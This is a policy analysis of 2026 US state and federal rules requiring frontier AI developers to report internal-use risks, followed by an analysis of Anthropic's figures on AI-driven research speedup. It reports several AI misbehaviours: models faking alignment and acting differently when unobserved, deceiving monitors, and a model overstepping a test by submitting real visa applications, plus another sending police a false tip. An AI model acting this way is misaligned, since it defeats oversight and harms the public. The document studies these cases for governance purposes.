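New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it was not specific enough. The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law more closely, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

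The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
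| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Alternative to a three-month schedule | Company sets it | Company requests it and the office must agree | Company proposes it and the agency must agree |
| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes one has occurred | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes one has occurred |
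| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The scheduling rules could make a practical difference. A company could tell California that it will file once a year, and the state would then have to argue that this schedule was unreasonable. In New York and Illinois, officials would have to agree to the schedule first.

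New York's office can also consider additional reporting requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. This power could matter more than anything in the table, because the office could try to require figures on AI's share of research without waiting for a new law. SB 53 has no comparable clause.

The states also differ on who else may see the summaries. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not summaries, so it is less clear that federal officials could get the summaries from those states.

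New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A developer that keeps a model entirely in San Francisco might avoid it but would still have to comply with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that the three laws will in practice work as a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states, although Congress may still override them.

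### What a summary can leave out

Each law describes the summary in a single sentence and does not list what it must contain. A company can comply without disclosing:

- what share of its research and engineering AI does;
- how much faster its research goes as a result;
- which models it runs internally, when it started using them or how many people use them;
- the test results behind its assessment.

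Suppose AI does 20 per cent of a developer's research work in one quarter and 80 per cent in the next, and the developer's research speedup rises from 1.2 to 2. If the developer concludes in both quarters that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to evade control, it could send California nearly the same summary twice, because faster research is not itself a catastrophic risk under the law.

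A careful company would probably mention the change, since a model that does more of the work has more opportunities to cause harm. The ban on misleading statements might also require it to say more if the old wording misrepresented the risk. Even then, it would not have to give a figure for the speedup.

SB 53 requires companies to summarise "any assessment" but does not directly require a new one every three months, so how much a company has to summarise depends largely on its own framework. A company that commits in its framework to assessing every new internal model must do so, while one that commits only to a yearly assessment may have little to report in the other three quarters. In Illinois, the duty to send summaries has no separate start date, so it appears to begin in 2027, a year before the duty to have a framework. During that year, the summaries will depend on assessments that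 companies make for other reasons, such as to comply with California's law.

### Unclear scope, fixed criteria and unequal information

In their January 2026 comparison of US and European rules, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight: unclear scope, criteria that suit fixed products better than changing systems, and unequal information between companies and regulators. They found all three in the California and New York laws; Illinois had not yet passed its own law.

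The scope of the state laws is unclear mainly because they do not define "extensively". A company must explain how it reviews risks before it uses a model extensively, but the term could refer to the number of users, the length of use, the amount of computing, or how much the company relies on the results. For example, a developer might give a new model to 50 researchers for two months, let it write much of the code for the next model, and still describe this as a limited trial.

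The word appears only in the item on reviewing risks before a decision, so its legal effect is narrower than that of the general regulatory threshold Kwon and Casper describe. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries apply to any amount of internal use. A company that avoids the word can delay its review, and may then have no assessment to summarise, but the law still applies to it.

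A precise definition would be difficult to write. Kwon and Casper point out that when a model automates research, the company is using a working tool and developing its next product at the same time. A law that exempted very little research could burden harmless experiments, while a broad exemption could let companies label ordinary use as research.

Fixed criteria are a problem because internal models can change every day. Companies release products in versions, partly because customers need them to stay stable. Inside a company, engineers can keep training a model on the company's own code, connect it to other models, or split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then alters every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company could treat each change as too small to disclose, as it could under the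 European Code of Practice. The next summary would cover the changes, three months after the last one.

Regulators must first find out which companies the law covers. To do so, they need to know how much compute a company used in training, but they often cannot demand the figure until they have shown that the law applies. New York's register helps, and Illinois has since adopted one. The problem is small for the best-known developers, because officials can easily guess that OpenAI or Google is above the thresholds. But a register does not list a company's internal models, so officials still may not know what to ask about.

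The states also have little ability to check what they receive. Kwon and Casper note that the laws require summaries instead of evaluation data, methods or logs, and that neither California nor New York has an independent way to verify those summaries. Illinois will require an outside auditor to judge whether each large developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and summaries. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but a compliance audit would not produce research figures that the law doesn't require.

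### A proposal for a fuller report

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a single report format for California, New York and the European Code of Practice. They designed the format to go beyond the legal minimum and to build on risk reports that Anthropic and other developers had already published.

The proposal covers threats from models that take harmful actions on their own initiative and from employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with models. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's research, a catastrophic attack, or an unauthorised copy of a model's weights outside the company's control. The state laws cover less of the threat from employees. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that an employee closely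 directed might not qualify.

For each threat, the company considers three risk factors:

- means, or whether the model or employee could cause the harm and hide it;
- motive, or whether they are inclined to;
- opportunity, or whether access limits and monitoring would stop them.

The company then uses the evidence to argue that internal use is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when the company regularly tries to defeat its own safeguards. Motive will probably matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

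The standard is whether internal use adds meaningfully more risk than AI systems that are already public. This keeps the report focused on how the internal model differs, such as weaker safeguards or wider permissions. One drawback is that as public models become more dangerous, an internal model can pass the comparison while posing a greater risk than before.

A company would decide when to report by asking three questions:

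1. Does the system pose a higher risk than any model the company has released? If not, it needs no new report beyond the legal minimum.
2. Has the risk from means, motive or opportunity increased since the last report, or is there no earlier safety argument for the system? If so, the company updates the report within 14 days.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, it files again, even if little has changed.

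To see how this would work, take an invented developer that filed its last summary on 31 January 2027. On 1 March it gives 400 researchers an unreleased model, Q, which is more capable than its public model, P. Q writes code, designs experiments and can start small training runs. Under a three-month schedule, the state would receive the next summary around 30 April. Under the proposal, the developer would file a full report by 15 March, with evidence such as this:

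| Risk factor | Harmful action by Q | Misuse by an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Q completes 70 per cent of a sample of the company's own coding tasks, and P completes 45 per cent. Experiments that AI designed use 30 per cent of research computing. | Test results show how much more help Q gives than P in dangerous fields |
| Motive | Q misbehaved in 3 of 1,000 tests in which it seemed to be unobserved. Staff recorded two unauthorised actions in normal use. | A summary of background checks and the number of security violations |
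| Opportunity | A person reviews all code before it enters production. Monitoring caught 92 of 100 planted violations. | The number of people at each level of access, and whether the company logs their use |

The developer would put the employee column in a confidential annex. It would also have to present the strongest argument against its own conclusion, for example that Q may recognise tests and behave better in them. If it left out a recommended type of evidence, it would explain why. It would describe its methods in a technical annex, in enough detail for an auditor or another developer to repeat the tests.

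Besides the measures in the example, Delaney and colleagues suggest gauging AI's contribution to research through spending on AI for research compared with researchers' salaries, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance, and staff surveys on how much AI helps. Officials could use these figures to follow research automation from one quarter to the next, which the statutory summaries do not allow. Delaney and colleagues describe such reporting as a possible early indicator of accelerating capabilities.

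However, the figures would mainly be evidence of what a model can do, and would not establish the research speedup. The format is voluntary, and a report does not have to include every item. Delaney and colleagues add that the format's value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

### The first year in California

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic gave staff access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If Anthropic chose to file every three months from 1 January, its first summary was due around 1 April, 36 days after internal use began and six days before the public announcement. On that schedule, California could have learned about the model slightly before the public did, if the summary mentioned it.

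SB 53 does not require the state to publish the summaries or count them, so outsiders cannot tell how many have been filed or what they contain. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report from January 2027, but it will contain only anonymised, combined information about safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California is putting the law into practice. Its overview does not give the number of summaries filed or describe their contents.

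Singer and colleagues describe the law as an attempt to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. For internal use, the checking is weaker than the disclosure because SB 53 itself gives the office no power to inspect a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary.

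More than ten months after the law took effect, basic questions about it were still open. Singer and colleagues ask which companies such laws should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate AI, get enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one specialist who knows these problems well. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic.

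In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further measures by 16 November. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists subjects including mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, ways to shut models down and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were not yet public when Moses wrote, at about the time they were due. Wider incident reporting could cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, and auditors inside a company could see which models its staff use. Moses's list does not include a duty to report how much research AI does.

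## Federal bills and executive measures of 2026

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would stop states from enforcing many of their rules for frontier developers. It would also require the largest developers to send the federal government a confidential summary of internal-use risks, much like the one that states require. Another House bill, introduced in June, would require developers to report certain models that can automate AI research. Congress has passed neither bill. President Trump's administration has issued an executive order, signed an accord with six companies and demanded that companies report incidents, but none of these steps clearly creates a legal duty to report.

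### From a broad draft to the FRONTIER Act

In 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, objected to President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers. On 4 June 2026 he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft to require reports directly by statute, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models" (Grande, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, 2026). The draft also had sections on worker protection, employment forecasts and cybersecurity. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation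 bill* (2026).

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines in nearly the same way as the state laws do, and it sorts companies into three classes. Each class also has the duties of the classes above it in the table.

| Class | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Public report on each new model at release, and incident reports |
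| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

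The bill's revenue threshold for a large developer is much lower than California's $500 million a year, so the bill would cover more companies funded mainly by investors, though still not a company with no revenue.

The Commerce Department could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them (summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If more efficient algorithms produced a powerful model with only 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

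### The summary and the incident report

At least every three months, a large developer would send Commerce a summary of an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. It could propose another reasonable schedule, subject to approval by the new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to review every summary and restrict access to staff who need it. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the summaries.

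The bill describes the summary much as California's SB 53 does, so neither would require a developer to mention a research speedup. The Under Secretary could set the format of these filings by regulation and might try to include a line for the speedup, but a company could object that a rule about format cannot add a new subject.

In other ways the FRONTIER Act is stricter than California's SB 53. A developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally at all, while SB 53 covers only "extensive" internal use. Each day of a violation would count as a separate violation, so a company that filed a summary 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

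The bill bans knowingly inaccurate statements only in the public report on a released model. If a company lied in a confidential summary, the government would have to rely on the general federal law against false statements to agencies. The bill also exempts the outside verifiers' reports from public-records requests, but not the summaries. Commerce would probably have to rely on existing exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep the summaries confidential.

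Incident reports have a shorter deadline. A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one of these has occurred:

- someone gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, changed them or stole them;
- a catastrophic risk led to actual harm;
- the developer lost control of a model;
- a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

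The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Unlike SB 53, the bill covers theft of weights and loss of control even when they cause no death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face would therefore probably have been reportable as a loss of control, provided the models involved were above the compute threshold. But the bill does not define "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a similar concern about the term "critical safety incident" in another proposal. It pointed out that a reportable cyber incident still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed a law requiring such reports for critical infrastructure.

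However officials interpret the four categories, a company that doubled its research pace without an accident would have nothing to report under them.

### Outside verifiers

The verifiers would have a better chance of noticing a speedup. Commerce would license independent verifiers, and each very large developer would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate for released models and internal use. It could request unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report to Commerce and the company at least every six months. If new information or model capabilities invalidated an earlier finding, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report.

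Suppose a verifier reports in January that a developer's internal AI use is acceptably safe because people review every change to the training code. By March, AI agents write so much code that the reviewers approve most changes after a glance. Once the verifier concludes that its January finding no longer holds, it must report this within a week, and its explanation would almost certainly have to describe how much work AI now does. If the company had instead hired more reviewers and maintained the quality of review, the verifier could leave the faster research out of its report.

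The Commerce Department could close this gap by regulation. After each assessment, the developer must file its own response, including any additional information the Under Secretary requires by rule. This is the bill's clearest way to get regular figures on AI's share of research, but it covers only very large developers and depends on the Under Secretary choosing to require those figures.

It would also be slow. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first verifier on 1 December 2027, companies would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until June 2029. Some models spend only weeks in internal use before release, so several generations could be released before a verifier reported on any of them.

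The verifiers would also apply an unusual standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could count faster research as one of those benefits, so one verifier might treat a speedup as evidence of danger while another counts it in the model's favour.

### Emergency orders

Unlike the state laws, the bill joins reporting to a power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work as follows:

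1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts no more than 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written reasons, for up to 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the current facts.

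An order would normally also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so a company could not avoid it by training a successor that way. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A research speedup alone would not justify an order. The Secretary would have to connect it to a specific danger of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. That might be possible if a company had let AI systems redesign their own monitoring, but it would be much harder if its researchers were simply working faster.

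This power strengthens the objection that disclosure leads to restriction. A company writing its quarterly summary would have a reason to disclose as little as the law allows, because the department receiving the summary could also shut the model down. But the bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When the administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, it had few rules to follow. Under the bill, the companies would have been entitled to written reasons, a hearing and eventually court review.

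### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks. The ban has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the aim as a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules.

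The meaning of "new" is not entirely clear. The ban on "enforcing" laws suggests that it applies to existing laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois. A state could argue that the duties its law imposes are not new if they predate the federal law or merely repeat it.

States might also keep some power over internal use. The bill's list of protected subjects includes the development, training, evaluation, release and deployment of models but does not name internal use, and the bill elsewhere defines deployment as giving a model to a third party. A state could require figures on research automation, perhaps as economic statistics, and argue that they concern neither deployment nor catastrophic risk. Companies would answer that using one model to build the next is part of development, and a court would have to decide.

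Replacing the state summaries with a federal one would have little effect on the reporting of research speedup, because neither has to cover it. The larger loss would be New York's power to consider additional reporting requirements without a new law.

### A report triggered by capability

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June. The bill would require the Commerce Department to designate models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have seven days to report certain behaviours, incidents or dangerous capabilities. The duty would apply whether or not a model had been released, so it could cover a model that only the company's staff use.

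Despite the bill's name, one of the triggers needs no incident at all. A developer would have to report evidence that a covered model:

- can "materially accelerate or automate" the research, engineering or improvement of advanced AI;
- has shown this ability "when unprompted"; and
- could, as the developer knows or reasonably believes, have serious implications for national security or public safety as a result.

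The "unprompted" condition could exclude almost all automated research. When an engineer asks an agent to design 50 experiments and run them overnight, the agent may do all the work, but the engineer prompted it. On a literal reading, the bill would cover only a model that started such work on its own. A looser reading would also cover a model that needs only a general goal. Moran's press release, on Capitol Releases, supports the looser reading, because it describes the trigger as evidence that a model can "autonomously accelerate" the development of more powerful systems. The bill does not define "unprompted", so Commerce would have to do so in its regulations or guidelines.

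Unlike the FRONTIER Act's incident report, the bill could reveal a research speedup that caused no incident, but only if the model met the condition about prompting and the developer recognised a serious danger. A company that believed its faster research was safe would not have to report it.

A trigger like this also gives officials different information from a periodic report. Suppose a company's research speedup is 1.2 in the first quarter, then 1.4, 1.7 and 2. Quarterly estimates would give officials all four numbers, so they could see the trend. Under a capability trigger, they might get one report, within a week of the company deciding that the acceleration had become "material". If it decided this early in the second quarter, officials would find out almost three months sooner than from the next quarterly filing.

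But if the company never reached that conclusion, officials would receive no report and could not tell the company from one whose research had not sped up. They would easily notice a missing quarterly filing. The trigger also gives a company a reason not to study its own speedup too closely. The weakness of periodic reports is the wait between filings, so Americans for Responsible Innovation would combine a quarterly filing with reports of material changes.

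Moran's bill goes further than the FRONTIER Act to encourage candour. Prosecutors, regulators and people suing the company could not use a report as evidence against the company, and no government could use the information to regulate it. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty itself and for responding to a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department could also inspect records, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million a day. It could add further triggers by regulation, perhaps including a numerical research speedup if it could link that number to serious harm.

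The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced AI systems unless they take part. The department could request information about a system, but the bill does not require developers to regularly report figures on their research, so officials would learn about a research speedup only if they asked or a company volunteered the information.

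### The June executive order and the September accord

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to frontier models. It created a framework that gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before public release, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick. Companies can decline to take part. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the framework relies on incentives instead of enforcement powers, and that companies do not need government approval to release a model.

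The director of the National Security Agency leads the selection of models for review. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that so much discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic. The review takes place shortly before release. Officials could learn from it that a model is good at research-coding tasks, but not how much faster its developer's research had become while staff were using it. A model that the company never releases would not prompt a review.

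The administration also drew up a more detailed framework but planned not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, a gap that the Hugging Face breach had exposed. Some industry representatives involved were working essentially from memory of what the White House had shown them.

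On 29 September, Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord endorses outside auditors and precautions against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by AI models. It is nonbinding, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). An auditor might discover a research speedup, but the accord gives the government no legal right to be told about it.

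### The incident-reporting demand of October

Ten days later the administration used much stronger language. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form during a test, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

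On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded with a statement telling all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. The task force called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduced the statement in full. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

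The statement is probably not legally binding. Federal officials can impose a duty on private companies only if a law gives them the authority, and the task force cited no such law. The only agreement it mentioned was its memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. The statement also did not define an incident, set a deadline in days or specify a penalty. Companies still have practical reasons to comply, since the government buys their products and several agencies can investigate them. One of the task force's leaders is the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

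The administration then began building the process it had declared mandatory. A few days after the statement, the task force held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a way for companies to report incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. Hoefer notes that these practices were voluntary.

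By 12 November, task force officials were urging agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer, according to an unnamed administration official quoted by Eastland. The task force officials worried that existing standards discouraged companies from sharing information. This incentive was a sharp change from the October warning, and it suggests that the administration did not expect threats alone to produce prompt and complete reports.

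Even with full compliance, the October demand would not reveal a research speedup that caused no incident. For example, officials would learn that a model had filed false visa applications during a test, but not that it had halved the time its developer needed to build a successor.

### Where the bills stand

Neither House bill appears to have moved beyond committee. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As of September, its last recorded action was its referral on 23 July to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As of July, the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, had one sponsor and was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

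All three bills, including the Senate's Risk Evaluation Act, will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Members of the new Congress can reintroduce them, but the committees and both chambers will have to consider them from the beginning. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes.

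The FRONTIER Act is better placed for this change because it already has Democratic sponsors. Its limits on state law could be harder to keep, since Democratic governors signed all three state laws it would affect and some members may not want to weaken them. Moran will be in the minority and will probably need a Democratic partner to get a hearing. The sponsors could use the new drafts to add figures on AI's share of research or on research speedup. Any bill that passes would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

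## Anthropic's published figures and what they say about research speedup

Neither the state laws nor the federal bills of 2026 clearly require developers to report their research speedup, so the public depends on figures that companies choose to publish. Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* has six main figures on how Claude helps build its successors. They cover code, staff estimates and test results, but none measures research speedup. The closest public estimate comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at the company. It concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

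### Code and staff estimates

Two of the figures come from Anthropic's records of merged code, which is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged lines, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic considers this a cautious count because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

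The same records show that the amount of code each engineer merged stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity and not quality.

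Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job for that long. It therefore gained a more reliable product rather than four years of labour. Counting lines of code can also miss some of AI's help, because using Claude to learn how existing code works adds no lines. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude most often for this and for fixing errors.

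In March 2026, Anthropic tried to measure output more directly by polling 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI model. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, to exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

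### Tests of Claude's research skills

The largest number in the paper, a 52-fold speedup, comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

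The result is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of task, but it measures the speedup of the small program, not of Anthropic's research. The size of the gain also depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains Anthropic's main models, so a 52-fold improvement there is very unlikely. Anthropic warns against reading the number as a real-world training speedup.

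Anthropic also had a Claude model review employees' Claude Code sessions and count a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer did not know in advance what the answer would look like, the success rate rose from about 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. Staff may have changed the tasks they delegated over that period, and Anthropic notes that such changes can move the rate in the short term. The rate also doesn't measure time saved, since a successful session might save a week or only ten minutes, and engineers still have to find and fix the failures.

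The last figure concerns judgement. Anthropic searched sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the human or the AI chose better. It favoured Mythos Preview in 64 per cent of 129 cases, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025.

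Anthropic chose these cases because the human had gone wrong, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The company also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of them. If detours made up one in ten of a researcher's decisions, Claude would suggest a better step in about 24 per cent of all decisions (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either number alone, because all the models were tested on the same cases.

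The paper also compares people and AI on a whole research problem: whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 per cent of the performance gap between a model trained with weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents did far better than the researchers, but a program could score every attempt at this problem, which is not true of most research.

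### From faster tasks to faster research

A simple formula shows how much a faster task speeds up a whole job. Let *p* be the share of working time that AI affects, and *s* the number of times faster that part becomes. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* days, so:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose Anthropic's engineers really code eight times faster, so *s* is 8. If coding used to take 80 per cent of a one-day job, the job now takes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 days, and the speedup is 3.3. If coding took 30 per cent, the job takes 0.7 + 0.04 = 0.74 days, and the speedup is only 1.4. Even infinitely fast coding could not raise the second figure above 1.43, because the other 70 per cent of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports an example of it in its own work, where engineers now produce code so quickly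 that human review has become a bottleneck.

Anthropic's 80 per cent figure for merged code is a share of lines, not of working time, so it can't be used as *p*. An engineer who spends a third of the week coding and the rest in meetings, reading results and planning experiments could have Claude write every line and still have a *p* of about 0.3.

The eightfold figure is not quite the right value for *s* either. In the first example, the engineer finishes 3.3 times as many jobs, and so merges only 3.3 times as much code if each job needs as much code as before. To merge eight times as much, engineers must also write more code per job or spend more of their time on work that needs code.

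Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a model that allows for this. Kwa (2026) assumes that people write more code when it becomes easier to produce, and that the extra code can partly replace other research work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code multiplies each researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The simpler formula gives 1.8 for the same inputs. Kwa's result barely changes if code is somewhat easier or harder to substitute for other work.

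The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed change. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write barely useful programs because doing so is now quick and fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

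### How limited computing power shrinks the effect

These are all estimates of how much more work people get done. AI research also needs chips to run experiments, and a researcher who thinks of four times as many experiments cannot run them all on the same cluster. In one common model, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. If computing power stays the same, four times the labour only doubles the pace.

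The table applies both formulas.

| Share of working time affected | Speedup of that part | Gain in research labour | Research speedup with the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 8 times | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 50 per cent | 8 times | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 80 per cent | 8 times | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 80 per cent | Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.2 |

This explains how Anthropic's staff could be right to report a fourfold gain while the company could also be right to estimate that overall progress was less than twice as fast. The square root is only an approximation, and nobody has measured the right exponent well. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55, which gives labour slightly more weight. On that estimate, Kwa's 2.8-fold gain in labour would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would require a gain in labour of about 3.5-fold.

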